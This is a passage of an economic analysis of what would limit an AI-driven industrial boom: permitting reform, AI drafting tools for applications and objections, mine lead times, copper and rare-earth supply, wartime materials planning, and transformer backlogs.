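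C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to answer similar objections from 17 state attorneys general. The firm's lawyers read the exception for applicable laws and regulations broadly, and think ordinary inspections and most penalties would fall outside the ban. They add that courts can generally still stop a project for breaking a law other than NEPA. A supporter paid for this opinion, but it addresses the final text, while Earthjustice wrote before the November changes. Courts will have to settle the question, and lenders won't have all the "certainty" they wanted until then.

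The criticism most relevant to industrial growth came from people who want faster permitting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that agencies can do permitting well only if Congress authorises and then provides enough money to rebuild their staff. A deadline does not increase the number of reviews an office can complete. Suppose an office has 20 reviewers who can each complete two reviews a year, but 80 reviews are needed. Its managers can miss half the deadlines, do half the work on each review, or hire more reviewers. BAAJA gives managers more reason to avoid the first option and, by keeping approvals in force, makes the second less risky.

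### Building before the air permit arrives

In May 2026 the EPA proposed letting builders put up the parts of a plant that emit nothing while they wait for the air permit. For decades it had interpreted the ban on building without a permit as covering foundations and building shells as well as boilers and furnaces. It began to relax this interpretation in September 2025, in a reply to officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, about a chip plant.

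A proposal has no legal force until the agency issues a final rule. Even then, many states run their own air programmes and can keep stricter definitions, so a builder would have to check each state's rule. Opponents could also argue in court that Congress banned construction of the whole "facility", and that a shell designed to hold boilers is part of it.

How much time an early start on construction saves depends on the rest of the schedule. If the transformer in the invented project from the first section arrives eight months early, the electricity is ready in month 33, but the plant opens in month 40 because construction has to wait for a 12-month permit. If crews can do eight months of building work during that wait, the plant opens in month 33. If the transformer arrives on its original date, the plant opens in month 41 whether or not crews start early.

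Chip plants would gain more than steel mills because their boilers, generators and exhaust systems take up a small part of the site. In a steel mill, the furnaces and their foundations are much of the plant, and building those would still have to wait for approval.

The main objection is that money already spent puts pressure on the regulator. While the factory is still a drawing, changing the site or layout at the agency's request costs little. Once a company has put up a billion-dollar shell and promised thousands of jobs, officials who refuse the permit leave an empty building, and politicians will blame them. Reviewers are also supposed to choose pollution controls before the design is fixed, and a finished shell may not have room for the best ones.

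The pressure can also work against the builder. If capital costs 10 percent a year, an idle $1 billion shell costs its owner $100 million a year, and the owner may accept strict conditions to open sooner. The effect therefore depends on whether the regulator can credibly refuse approval, which it probably can't in a town that has competed hard for the plant.

Building early can shift the wait to later in a project without removing it. At Project Jupiter, a vast data-centre campus in southern New Mexico, finished buildings are waiting for power and an air permit. A developer can build data halls early because they emit very little, but the halls can't run without electricity. If the developer generates that electricity on site by burning gas, the generators need an air permit, and the project still has to wait for it however early the halls are built.

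Building before the permit arrives also ties up more materials during the wait than holding off would. If crews spend a year on a building that then stands empty for another year, its construction lag rises from about six months to 18. The owner can limit the loss by not buying servers until the power is certain, since servers cost far more than the halls and lose value quickly. The risk can still be worth taking for a single project, because the building will be ready on the day the permit arrives. But an economy that did this everywhere would have a large part of its steel and concrete tied up in empty buildings.

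### Statutory time limits in Europe

The European Union has set legal time limits for approving factories. Its Net-Zero Industry Act, in force since June 2024, covers plants that make clean technology such as batteries, solar panels and heat pumps. The Critical Raw Materials Act, in force since May 2024, covers mines and processing plants that the European Commission names as strategic projects.

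| Type of project | Ordinary limit | Limit for strategic projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-technology plant making less than 1 gigawatt of equipment a year | 12 months | 9 months |
| Larger clean-technology plant | 18 months | 12 months |
| Raw-material processing or recycling | None in the Act | 15 months |
| Mine | None in the Act | 27 months |

These limits are shorter than the average of 4.5 years for a full American impact statement, but the two periods measure different things. The European period starts only when officials accept an application as complete, and it excludes the time the developer spends preparing the environmental report, which can require a year or more of fieldwork. Officials can also extend the limits in exceptional cases, by up to six months for a mine.

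It is too early to know whether governments will meet the time limits for approving raw materials projects. The Commission named its first 47 strategic projects inside the EU in March 2025. If a company filed a complete application for a mine that day, the 27-month limit would run until June 2027. The first limits for processing plants expired only in 2026.

An earlier EU directive, from 2018, set a general limit of two years for permits for new renewable power plants. In 2022 the energy think tank Ember found that permits for onshore wind farms took longer than that in all 18 EU countries it examined. The comparison may be too harsh, because wind farms arouse more opposition than most factories. Still, it suggests that a time limit has little effect if the permitting office lacks staff and faces no consequences for being late. Under the newer laws, silence from the office counts as consent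 for some intermediate steps of a strategic project, but not for the final decision. BAAJA lets applicants sue, which is stronger on paper, but they may be reluctant to sue the office that has to approve their factory.

### AI that writes applications and objections

Staff shortages are the part of the problem AI seems best suited to solve. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has built PermitAI, a set of tools that helps officials search thousands of past NEPA documents. In June 2025 the British government announced Extract, which uses Google's Gemini model to turn old planning records and maps into usable data. In trials it took about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. That is a large time saving on one clerical task, but the government did not measure how much sooner applicants received decisions.

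BAAJA should bring more such tools into use. It requires common data standards, prototype software for environmental reviews, a shared electronic permit system, and progress reports to Congress. Applicants can also use AI to draft documents and find gaps before an official does, which could save months where agencies return incomplete applications.

But opponents can use the same technology. In November 2025 the Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that charges £45 to scan a planning application, find grounds for objection and draft a letter. Its founders said they wanted to help people who could not afford a planning consultant. Planning lawyers feared that it would flood councils with long objections, some citing cases that do not exist, and that officials would have to check every one.

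Where American law lets people sue only over issues they raised during the comment period, a careful opponent has reason to raise every conceivable issue, and AI lets them do so with little effort. An agency can use its own AI to group the duplicates and draft replies, so the extra volume need not cause a delay. But somebody has to investigate each new and valid objection. AI will probably find more of those too, which would improve decisions and slow them down.

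Other steps would take as long as before, even with unlimited AI:

- The law fixes some periods, such as the 30 days of public comment on a large air permit.
- Fieldwork follows the seasons. Biologists can look for some plants only when they flower, and a year of air measurements takes a year. Cheap sensors and drones would let more sites do this work at once, but none of them would finish sooner.
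- Many decisions need an official's signature, a vote by elected councillors or a ruling by a judge. AI can prepare the papers, but only a government can add people or give the decision to a machine.

Firms can overlap the legal and seasonal waits by preparing many sites in advance, but approvals still need human decisions, which limits how many can be granted each year. Governments could raise that limit fairly cheaply by hiring more officials, since an official's salary is tiny compared with the cost of a factory, but they would have to keep hiring for as long as industry kept doubling.

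### Whether a willing host always exists

Binder's answer to all of this is competition between governments. No company needs permission from every government. If one state or country refuses, another will want the jobs, tax revenue and eventually military strength that new industry brings. Some governments that refuse will change their minds when they see their rivals pull ahead.

Compound growth makes this a serious argument. Suppose the willing host starts with 1 percent of the world's industrial capacity and expands at 0.59 a year, Binder's headline rate, while everyone else grows at 0.03. The host overtakes the rest of the world combined in about eight years. At 0.23 a year, Binder's slower rate, which assumes today's working hours and normal consumption, it takes about 23 years. A host that starts with 30 percent, roughly China's share of world manufacturing, overtakes the rest in a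 year and a half at the faster rate. These times leave out the slow first doubling, which would take longest in a small country with few industries of its own.

Local opposition often moves a project only a short distance. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data-centre scheme called Project Blue, and the developer continued with a plan for the same site outside the city's jurisdiction. The same year the chip-packaging company Amkor moved a planned factory to another part of Peoria, Arizona, after residents near the first site objected, and broke ground that October. In both cases Binder's willing host was nearby. But these were single projects in a state that wants them. If a region had to take a hundred plants, opponents would have much more in common, and they could ask state governments for a general ban.

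A host also needs electricity, water, land and suppliers, and many willing places lack them. Singapore has one of the shortest permit and design periods in Exyte's comparison of chip plants, but in 2019 it stopped approving new data centres for about three years because they used so much of its power and land. TSMC found that Phoenix lacked the builders, inspectors and rules to finish a fab quickly, even though the government strongly wanted one. A small host would have to import nearly everything at first, so its growth would depend on countries that may have refused to host the factories.

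Those countries can also refuse to sell, so a factory can still be delayed by the need for a foreign government's approval. The United Arab Emirates has cheap energy, empty land and an enthusiastic government, and in May 2025 it agreed with Washington to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Nvidia chips for it still needed American export licences, and the Emirati company G42 got its first approval only in November. The Netherlands has never let ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, ship them to China. China restricts exports of rare earths and some battery technology.

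China is the host most likely to manage despite export controls, because it already makes most kinds of machinery and has a large grid. The controls would slow its production of advanced chips much more than its production of steel, motors or solar panels. Binder's argument is therefore stronger for the world's total industrial output than for any one country's, and stronger for ordinary goods than for those with a single supplier. It also depends on the large industrial powers continuing to compete. If the United States and China both decided to slow the build-out, smaller hosts would struggle to get the machines.

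## Whether raw materials can be supplied fast enough

A builder with every permit still needs steel, copper, cement and hundreds of other materials. A material can run short because the ground holds too little ore, because mines and refineries can't expand fast enough, or because the people who control the supply won't sell. People often confuse these problems, though they have different remedies. In 2025 several car factories stopped because they lacked magnets containing dysprosium, a rare-earth metal whose reserves would last more than 230 years at present output. No single seller controls the copper supply, but new copper mines take a very long time to open.

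### How much ore is left

Reserves are the ore that companies could profitably mine today. Resources also include poorer deposits and deposits that geologists expect to find. Binder examines both for each metal in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Iron reserves would last 76 years at present output, and iron resources are several times larger. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. Copper reserves are 980 million tonnes, which would last 43 years at the current mining rate of about 23 million tonnes a year.

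These lifetimes are much shorter in a fast-growing economy. If copper mining doubled every two years, the reserves would last about eight years, and the 5 to 6 billion tonnes of total resources about 13. Reserves grow when prices rise, because poorer ore becomes worth mining. Miners now dig copper ore that is about 0.5 percent metal, down from roughly 2 percent in 1900. But halving the metal content means crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, so Binder assumes it also doubles the machinery needed.

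He estimates that building up twice today's stock of capital would lower the grade of copper ore to 0.37 percent and raise the mining capital needed per tonne by a factor of 1.4. At ten times today's stock, the grade would be 0.15 percent and the factor 3.3. Near 0.1 percent, copper atoms are held inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and freeing them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

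Binder's own figures suggest that the limit could arrive sooner than this smooth decline implies. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and Binder assumes that nearly all of it is still in use. Increasing that stock tenfold would take another 7,200 million tonnes, which is more than the estimated resources. At his headline growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy would need that much copper in four years. Binder accepts that his extrapolation probably breaks down at that point, and he relies on aluminium to replace copper. An aluminium cable weighs half as much as a copper one that carries the same current, but its cross-section is about 1.6 times as large. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

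### What costlier extraction does to growth

Binder tests how poorer deposits would affect growth by multiplying the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output, then recalculating the economy's maximum growth rate. He starts from 0.79 a year, the rate when plants run round the clock and the cost of robots is included.

| Capital needed for extraction | All mining, oil and gas | Doubling time | Oil and gas only | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only |
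|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.79 | 11 months | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 times | 0.70 | 12 months | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 5 times | 0.50 | 17 months | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 20 times | 0.17 | 50 months | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Oil and gas account for most of the reduction in growth because they have by far the most capital of any extractive industry. Realistic depletion of metals over the first several doublings lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02. Binder thinks even that is an overestimate, since manufacturers would switch to cheaper materials.

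Binder says oil is the only resource that would truly run short. People have already burned about half of the recoverable oil, and he calculates that the rest could not support an economy five times today's size with current technology. The economy would have to run on coal and gas for longer or switch to electricity, at the lower growth rates he gives for solar and nuclear power.

The test covers the cost of extraction but not the years needed to open a mine. In the basic model, a mining company that buys more machines immediately produces more ore. The version with construction lags gives a mine the same six-month average lag as any other structure and allows no time to find a deposit. So the results are good evidence that poorer ore would not by itself stop rapid growth, but they provide little evidence about how soon the next mine could open.

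### From discovery to production

Geologists search for signs of ore and drill test holes, most of which find nothing worth mining. When they do find a deposit, they drill it on a grid to learn its size and grade. Engineers then write a series of studies, ending with the feasibility study that lenders want to see. The owner must get permits and finance and formally decide to build before crews dig the pit or shaft and build the processing plant, roads, power supply and a dam to hold the waste.

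Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, reports that 232 mining projects tracked by the data company S&P Global average 16 years from discovery to production. The 203 mines that have opened took an average of 14 years. The other 29 have been through feasibility studies but have not opened. Their average is nearly 30 years, based on opening dates given by the owners or, where there were none, estimated by S&P. Manalo attributes the longer time largely to permitting delays. For copper, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the time at around 17 years, according to Mining.com's *Acid test*.

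*Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) breaks down the development time of an earlier S&P sample of 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023, and gives these averages in years.

| Mines | Search, drilling and studies | Wait for the decision to build | Construction to start-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
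| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| All (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

About three-quarters of the time needed to open a mine goes on search, drilling and studies, and about 15 percent on construction. S&P does not list permitting time separately. Manalo (2024) attributes the wait between the final study and the start of construction to finance and construction permits, but some environmental work and approvals take place in the longer period before that wait. Permit problems are the main reason for delays to mines due to open in 2026 or later.

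Countries with faster permitting do not always develop mines much faster. Manalo (2023) reports that permitting takes seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Canada and Australia. Including mines that have not opened, Bonakdarpour and colleagues put the average time from discovery to production at 29 years in the United States, 27 in Canada and 20 in Australia. The American mining industry's trade association, which wants easier permits, supported the Bonakdarpour study, though S&P says the association provided no data.

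Some of the wait is idle time that high prices could remove. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, 12 of them after its feasibility studies, because it kept changing owners and had trouble raising money. A deposit found when metal is cheap can sit untouched for a decade. A long average therefore does not show that the work itself takes that long. Times in the 2023 study ranged from six to 32 years.

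Mine lead times have grown, though probably by less than S&P's headlines suggest. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) compares mines that opened in the 1990s with mines that opened between 2020 and 2024. But the 2026 edition of the study covers only deposits found since 1990, and on that basis no mine that opened in the 1990s could have taken more than nine years. The 2024 edition allows a fairer comparison between later periods, in which lead times rose from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–09 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–23.

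For the first few years of a boom, the last two stages matter most. A copper company with a finished study needs a little under four years on average to open a mine. Growth soon uses up the deposits that have already been studied, and then the time spent searching for new ones matters too. At 0.59 a year, an economy grows more than 12,000-fold in 16 years, so explorers would have to start looking now for thousands of times as many deposits as the world uses today. Nobody would plan that far ahead, so a fast-growing economy would have to find and open mines in far less time, or use materials that don't require new mines.

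AI could speed up the analysis of geological data, and robot crews could drill many deposits at once. Digging a mine is harder to speed up because some steps must happen in sequence. The Resolution deposit in Arizona, discovered in 1995, lies about a kilometre underground, so its owners have to dig down to it before they can mine it. Its federal environmental study was approved in March 2026, but the project still needs state permits for water, air and waste. Several Native American tribes consider the site sacred. Rio Tinto's copper chief now says production could slip to the mid-2030s, some 40 years after the discovery.

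### Doubling the supply of copper

The world used almost 28 million tonnes of refined copper in 2025. The IEA expects that to rise by about 7 million tonnes by 2040. Even with this modest growth, mine supply from present projects would fall about 25 percent short of requirements in 2035. If a robot boom instead doubled demand in four years, roughly the time Binder allows for the first doubling of industry, annual supply would have to rise by about 28 million tonnes. The table shows one way suppliers might achieve this, on generous assumptions.

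| Source | Assumption | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing mines | Raise output by a quarter | 6 |
| New mines | Eleven open, each the size planned for Resolution | 5 |
| Scrap | Recyclers double the copper they recover | 5 |
| Aluminium | Replaces copper in a fifth of the enlarged demand | 11 |
| Total | | 27 |

The total falls just short, and every increase it includes would be hard to achieve. Existing mines lost 1.5 million tonnes of output to accidents and other disruptions in 2025, so part of their increase would be recovery. But Indonesia's Grasberg mine, which was hit by a mudflow that September, will not fully recover until 2028. Expanding an existing mine has also become 65 percent more capital-intensive since 2020 and now costs about as much as building a new one. Opening eleven mines the size of Resolution in four years would be extraordinary, given how long Resolution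 itself has taken.

Spending more money can't easily increase the supply of copper scrap, because most copper stays in walls, cables and machines for decades. The amount of scrap available today depends on how much copper people bought a generation ago, and in the mid-1990s the world used less than half as much as it does now. Scrap can therefore supply a smaller share of an economy's copper when that economy grows faster.

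Aluminium is the most important substitute in this example, and the amounts of metal and electricity required are manageable. Replacing 11 million tonnes of copper would take about 5.5 million tonnes of aluminium, or 7 to 8 percent of what the world now smelts in a year. At 15 megawatt-hours a tonne, smelting it would use about 80 terawatt-hours of electricity, less than 0.3 percent of annual world consumption. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those wound with copper, so engineers would have to redesign them.

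The second doubling is harder because it comes about two years after the first, and a copper mine takes 2.4 years to build. If mines added another quarter to their output while scrap stayed level, aluminium would have to replace copper in more than half of copper's current uses. That is conceivable, since most copper carries electricity, which aluminium can also do, but the easy replacements in long cables would already have been made. If engineers could not switch that fast, a shortage of copper would slow whatever depends on it, including new power grids.

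Smelting capacity would not be the first limit on copper supply. Smelters have so little ore to process that the benchmark fee they charge mines fell to zero for 2026, and plants outside China use less than 70 percent of their capacity. Mines that produce over 15 percent of the world's new copper don't need smelters, because they dissolve the metal out of the rock with sulphuric acid, but that acid became scarce in 2026. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February cut off about half of the world's seaborne trade in sulphur, the raw material for the acid, and China banned acid exports from May until the end of the year. Some copper producers reportedly had only 30 to 60 days of stock, so the shortage could stop mines that have plenty of ore and machinery.

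High prices will encourage suppliers to produce more, but they won't deter many buyers. Copper rose above $14,000 a tonne in May 2026. According to the IEA, copper makes up only 10 to 15 percent of the price of transformers and power cables, so if the copper price doubled, the price of a transformer would rise by about 10 to 15 percent. That increase would matter little to companies building factories that pay for themselves in a year.

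### Steel, copper and aluminium in the war economy

The United States ran short of raw materials during its industrial build-up in the Second World War. Through 1941 and early 1942, the armed forces placed orders without knowing whether industry could fill them all. Officers gave urgent contracts a priority rating so that mills would fill those orders first. But they soon issued top ratings for more metal than the mills could make, so mills could no longer use the ratings to decide which orders to fill first.

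New plants made the shortage worse at first, because building a tank factory takes steel that could have gone into tanks. In July 1942 the government cancelled a shipyard that the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins was already constructing in New Orleans, because there was not enough steel for the 200 cargo ships it was meant to build. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent silver to replace it in heavy electrical conductors. The uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, alone used more than 13,000 tonnes of this silver.

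Simon Kuznets, an economist at the War Production Board, calculated how much the economy could produce. He and his colleagues concluded that the military's plans for 1942 and 1943 were too large, and that starting everything would leave the country with half-finished plants and tanks without engines. General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, rejected their report in September 1942 and wanted it hidden, in what became known as the feasibility dispute. By October the board was telling the Joint Chiefs of Staff that their 1943 programme would cost about $93 billion, while industry could produce about $75 billion. In November the chiefs cut the programme to about $80 billion.

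The government then replaced priority ratings with the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in the spring of 1943 and took full effect that July. It worked in quarterly rounds:

1. The Army, Navy and other agencies listed how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes would need.
2. The War Production Board compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency a share.
3. Each agency cut its programme to fit and passed its share down to its contractors, who passed parts of it to their own suppliers.
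4. Mills filled orders that came with an allotment.

The plan stopped agencies from starting more projects than they could finish, so less steel sat idle in projects waiting for something else. It did not increase the supply of metal. Controlling only three metals was enough because almost every project needed at least one of them.

Between 1940 and 1943, American aluminium output rose about 4.5-fold, steel output by a third, and copper mine output by a quarter. By 1944 the government was closing some of its new aluminium smelters. Copper mines needed government help to achieve even their smaller increase. The government paid them a premium for output above their quotas and released soldiers to work in them.

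The need for soldiers suggests that there was a shortage of miners as well as ore, and robots would have helped with the labor shortage. Decisions by steelmakers and planners also slowed the growth of steel output. Steelmakers had resisted expansion before the war because they feared being left with idle mills after it. During the war, planners limited new mills because building them would use up steel for a year or more before they produced any. An automated economy would also have to choose between using steel to build more mills and using it for more immediate needs.

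### The polysilicon shortage of 2021 to 2023

Polysilicon is the purified silicon in solar panels. In 2020 its price fell below $7 a kilogram, and producers closed plants. The South Korean company OCI closed those that supplied the solar industry. Demand for panels then rose faster than producers had prepared for, and by 2022 the price was close to $40.

Chinese companies responded by building enormous new plants, many of them in one to two years. Using human workers, they raised China's output from about 0.5 million tonnes in 2021 to 1.4 million in 2023, a growth rate of 0.52 a year, or a doubling in about 16 months. The price fell below $10 in mid-2023, and by 2024 most producers were losing money.

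Polysilicon is probably the best modern evidence for the optimistic view of materials. Buyers paid very high prices for around two years while supply caught up, but the delay led to a surplus. Conditions for expansion were unusually good, though. The ore is quartz, which is common, and a polysilicon plant is a chemical factory that owners can build wherever power is cheap. Local governments in China were eager to have the plants. The industry was also small enough to draw steel, equipment and electricity from the rest of the economy, which would not be possible for all industries at once.

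The polysilicon surplus did not reach all buyers. In June 2022 the United States began blocking goods linked to Xinjiang, a major polysilicon region, unless importers could show that they were made without forced labour. Polysilicon from outside China still sold for more than $20 a kilogram after the Chinese price collapsed.

### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry, which makes them hard to separate. Four of them go into the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors and robots. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets.

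In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. Several carmakers cut production or closed plants for a time, and Ford shut its Chicago factory for a week. Exports recovered over the following months as officials granted licences.

Rare earths account for less than 1 percent of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add just 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. Carmakers would gladly have paid that, but they stopped production because many could not get a licence at any price for several weeks. In Binder's growth model, an input this small is harmless because the model includes its cost but not the possibility that its owner will refuse to sell.

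In October 2025, China extended licensing to some goods made abroad with even trace amounts of Chinese rare earths, according to *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET. China suspended the new rules for a year after the US and Chinese presidents met that autumn. It kept the April licensing requirements, as the Washington think tank FDD (2025) pointed out. The controls stood as follows in early December 2026.

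| Control | What it covers | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 licences | Samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium, yttrium and related magnets | In force |
| October 2025 rules | Five more rare earths, processing equipment and foreign-made goods with Chinese content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| December 2024 ban on sales to the US | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
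| January 2026 restrictions on Japan | Goods with both civilian and military uses | No suspension announced |

China's suspensions of its export controls are short and recent. On 9 November, a day before the October rules were due to return, AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, covered the first extension. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported the other on 24 November. Between those dates, Presidents Trump and Xi held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen but left their disputes over export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). On 1 December, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence for each sale of the seven elements.

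China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but Beijing held back sales to the United States and restricted those to Japan (Hsiao, 2026, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*). So although China had plenty of magnets to sell, a factory's access to them depended on its country.

With enough money, companies can build a second supply chain, but slowly. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion over ten years. Companies plan more mines than refineries, and more refineries than magnet plants, so extra ore from new mines may still have to go to China. Some of the equipment has few suppliers outside China and takes several years to arrive. For one process that improves magnets, only one company outside China supplies the equipment, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

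Buyers of rare earths can also use less. China held back exports once before, in 2010, when prices rose as much as tenfold, according to the IEA. Japan's government worked with manufacturers to redesign products and cut the country's rare-earth demand by 30 percent. But prices collapsed when China's exports resumed, and Molycorp, the main American producer, went bankrupt in 2015. China's share of the magnet market rose from about half in 2005 to 94 percent in 2024.

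Stockpiling is a cheaper defence against supply disruptions than building a new industry. The IEA estimates that holding a year's supply of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China would have a net cost of around $200 million a year. A stockpile of that size would have kept the carmakers running in 2025. An economy that doubled every two years would also have to double its stockpile every two years, buying the extra material from the supplier it was guarding against.

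### Why some shortages end quickly

The supply of aluminium in wartime and the supply of polysilicon both grew at about 0.5 a year, close to Binder's headline rate for a fully automated economy. Copper and steel supply grew far more slowly.

| Material | Period | Growth in output | Growth rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon, China | 2021–23 | 2.8-fold | 0.52 |
| Aluminium, United States | 1940–43 | 4.5-fold | 0.50 |
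| Steel, United States | 1940–43 | 1.3-fold | 0.09 |
| Mined copper, United States | 1940–43 | 1.2-fold | 0.07 |

The two fast materials are made from common ores, and most of the difficulty is in processing them. Their producers, such as polysilicon companies, could build many similar plants at once, wherever they chose. A copper company has to mine where the deposit is, and each deposit needs its own drilling, design, permits and local consent. In Ecuador, for example, the government revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold project four months after granting it, following protests from people who feared for their water supply.

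Steel is one of the materials whose supply can grow quickly, because iron ore is abundant and most of the work is done in mills. Steel production grew slowly in the 1940s because the industry was already huge and planners chose to make weapons rather than build mills. In a long boom without a wartime deadline, it would be better to build the mills first.

The supply of by-products responds weakly to price for a different reason. Gallium, which goes into some chips, comes mainly from aluminium and zinc production, and no company would open an aluminium plant just for the gallium. The IEA notes that the supply of such metals responds less to demand. This would be less of a problem in an economy that was already building aluminium plants, provided that their owners installed equipment to recover the gallium. Dysprosium would be harder to supply. Binder calculates that getting enough for five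 to ten times today's magnets could mean mining and processing other rare earths weighing 50 to 100 times as much as the dysprosium, most of which nobody would want.

Even when a shortage is easy to fix, investors have to believe it will last before they will pay for new supply. Lithium prices more than doubled between January 2025 and April 2026, but lithium companies had cut their investment by around 40 percent in 2025, after an earlier slump. Steelmakers also feared overbuilding in 1940, and Molycorp's bankruptcy gives investors in rare earths reason to be cautious. A government can help by guaranteeing a price or buying the output, as the US government did for copper in the Second World War. Advanced economies promised about $65 billion of public money for critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, though they have paid out much less.

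Investment cannot quickly overcome a shortage if the only large supplier of a material refuses to sell. Elon Musk told investors in April 2025 that China's export licences for magnets had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Analysts estimate that a humanoid contains a few kilograms of these magnets. At 3 kilograms each, 20 million robots a year would need 60,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter of current world production. Chinese magnet makers could probably add that much within a few years. A robot maker in the United States or Japan would still need either Beijing's permission to buy them or a new magnet industry at home, and the machines for making magnets also have waiting lists.

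## Whether equipment can be made and delivered in time

Magnet-making machines have waiting lists because other factories build them to order, and those factories are busy. Much of a new plant's other equipment is also built to order. A builder can buy standard pumps and forklifts from stock, but manufacturers don't stock large transformers, gas turbines or chip-printing machines, because each costs millions of dollars and may suit only one customer. These manufacturers also avoid keeping spare capacity, since it earns nothing between booms.

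A buyer waits first for the orders ahead in the queue and then for the work itself:

wait = orders ahead ÷ yearly output + time to make and deliver one unit

Suppose a maker builds 200 transformers a year, has 300 orders ahead of yours, and needs nine months to make and deliver each one. You would wait 18 months in the queue and nine for manufacture and delivery, or 27 in all. If the maker doubled its output, the queue would fall to nine months and your total wait to 18, even though each transformer still took nine months to make and deliver.

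### How a large power transformer is made

A transformer changes the voltage of electric current. It has two coils of copper wire around a shared steel core, and the ratio of their voltages equals the ratio of their turns. To bring 138,000 volts down to 13,800, one coil needs ten times as many turns as the other. Large factories take their power at high voltage, so they need at least one transformer to run.

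Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, says transformer output is hard to expand because production needs specialised materials and skilled manual labour, and because buyers each want their own design. All three factors come up in the production steps, which roughly follow the order in Prolec GE Waukesha's *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (2024).

1. Engineers design the unit for its site, and the buyer approves the drawings.
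2. Workers cut and stack the core from thin sheets of electrical steel, an alloy whose crystals the mill lines up so that it magnetises easily in one direction. The United States has only one producer.
3. Winders wrap insulated copper around cylinders to form the coils, largely by hand, and fit the coils onto the core.
4. An oven dries the insulation. The paper and pressboard hold 8 to 10 percent water by weight, according to the US maker Virginia Transformer, and water weakens them. The operator alternates heat and vacuum until the water content is below 0.5 percent, the usual standard given by Your Electrical Guide. Five tonnes of insulation would start with 400 to 500 kilograms of water and finish with less than 25.
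5. Workers lower the dried core and coils into a steel tank and fill it with oil.
6. Technicians test the finished unit, partly at voltages well above normal. If it fails, they may have to open the tank and rebuild a coil.
7. Crews drain the oil, remove the outer fittings, move the transformer to its site and put it back together.

None of these steps takes years. *Powered Up*, an older Industry Today profile of Virginia Transformer, lists typical waits of 40 weeks to a year at other transformer makers, including any queue.

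### Waits and prices in late 2026

Lead times rose from about six months to more than two years since 2022, according to a Johns Hopkins University study that Trapnell (2026) covered in November 2026 in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*. The same month, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reported waits of more than three years for some orders. Analysts at the consultancy PwC put the wait for the highest-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026).

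The most often quoted average waits for transformers are older. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025, which found waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects power stations to the grid. If building a transformer takes about a year, nearly 60 percent of a 128-week wait is time in the queue.

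Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed by POWER Magazine, denies that there is a transformer shortage. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because they buy only from familiar makers. He has a financial interest in saying this, since he earns 12 to 15 percent on each sale, and the magazine could not confirm his claim. But it is plausible that some smaller factories have spare capacity. A builder in a hurry might save a year by accepting an unfamiliar supplier, although this would stop working once everyone did it.

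Prices also suggest a backlog of orders. POWER Magazine reports that power transformers cost 77 percent more in 2025 than in 2019. Higher steel and copper prices explain part of the increase, but Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that makers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled.

This shortage arose while demand was growing slowly by the standards of an industrial explosion. US demand for power transformers rose by 119 percent between 2019 and 2025, a growth rate of about 0.13 a year, which doubles demand roughly every five years. Binder's headline rate of 0.59 is more than four times as high.

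Transformer makers have begun to expand. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) describes the Mississippi project in this table, and POWER Magazine describes the others.

| New US plant | Cost | Production starts |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, North Carolina | $150 million | Early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | 2027 |
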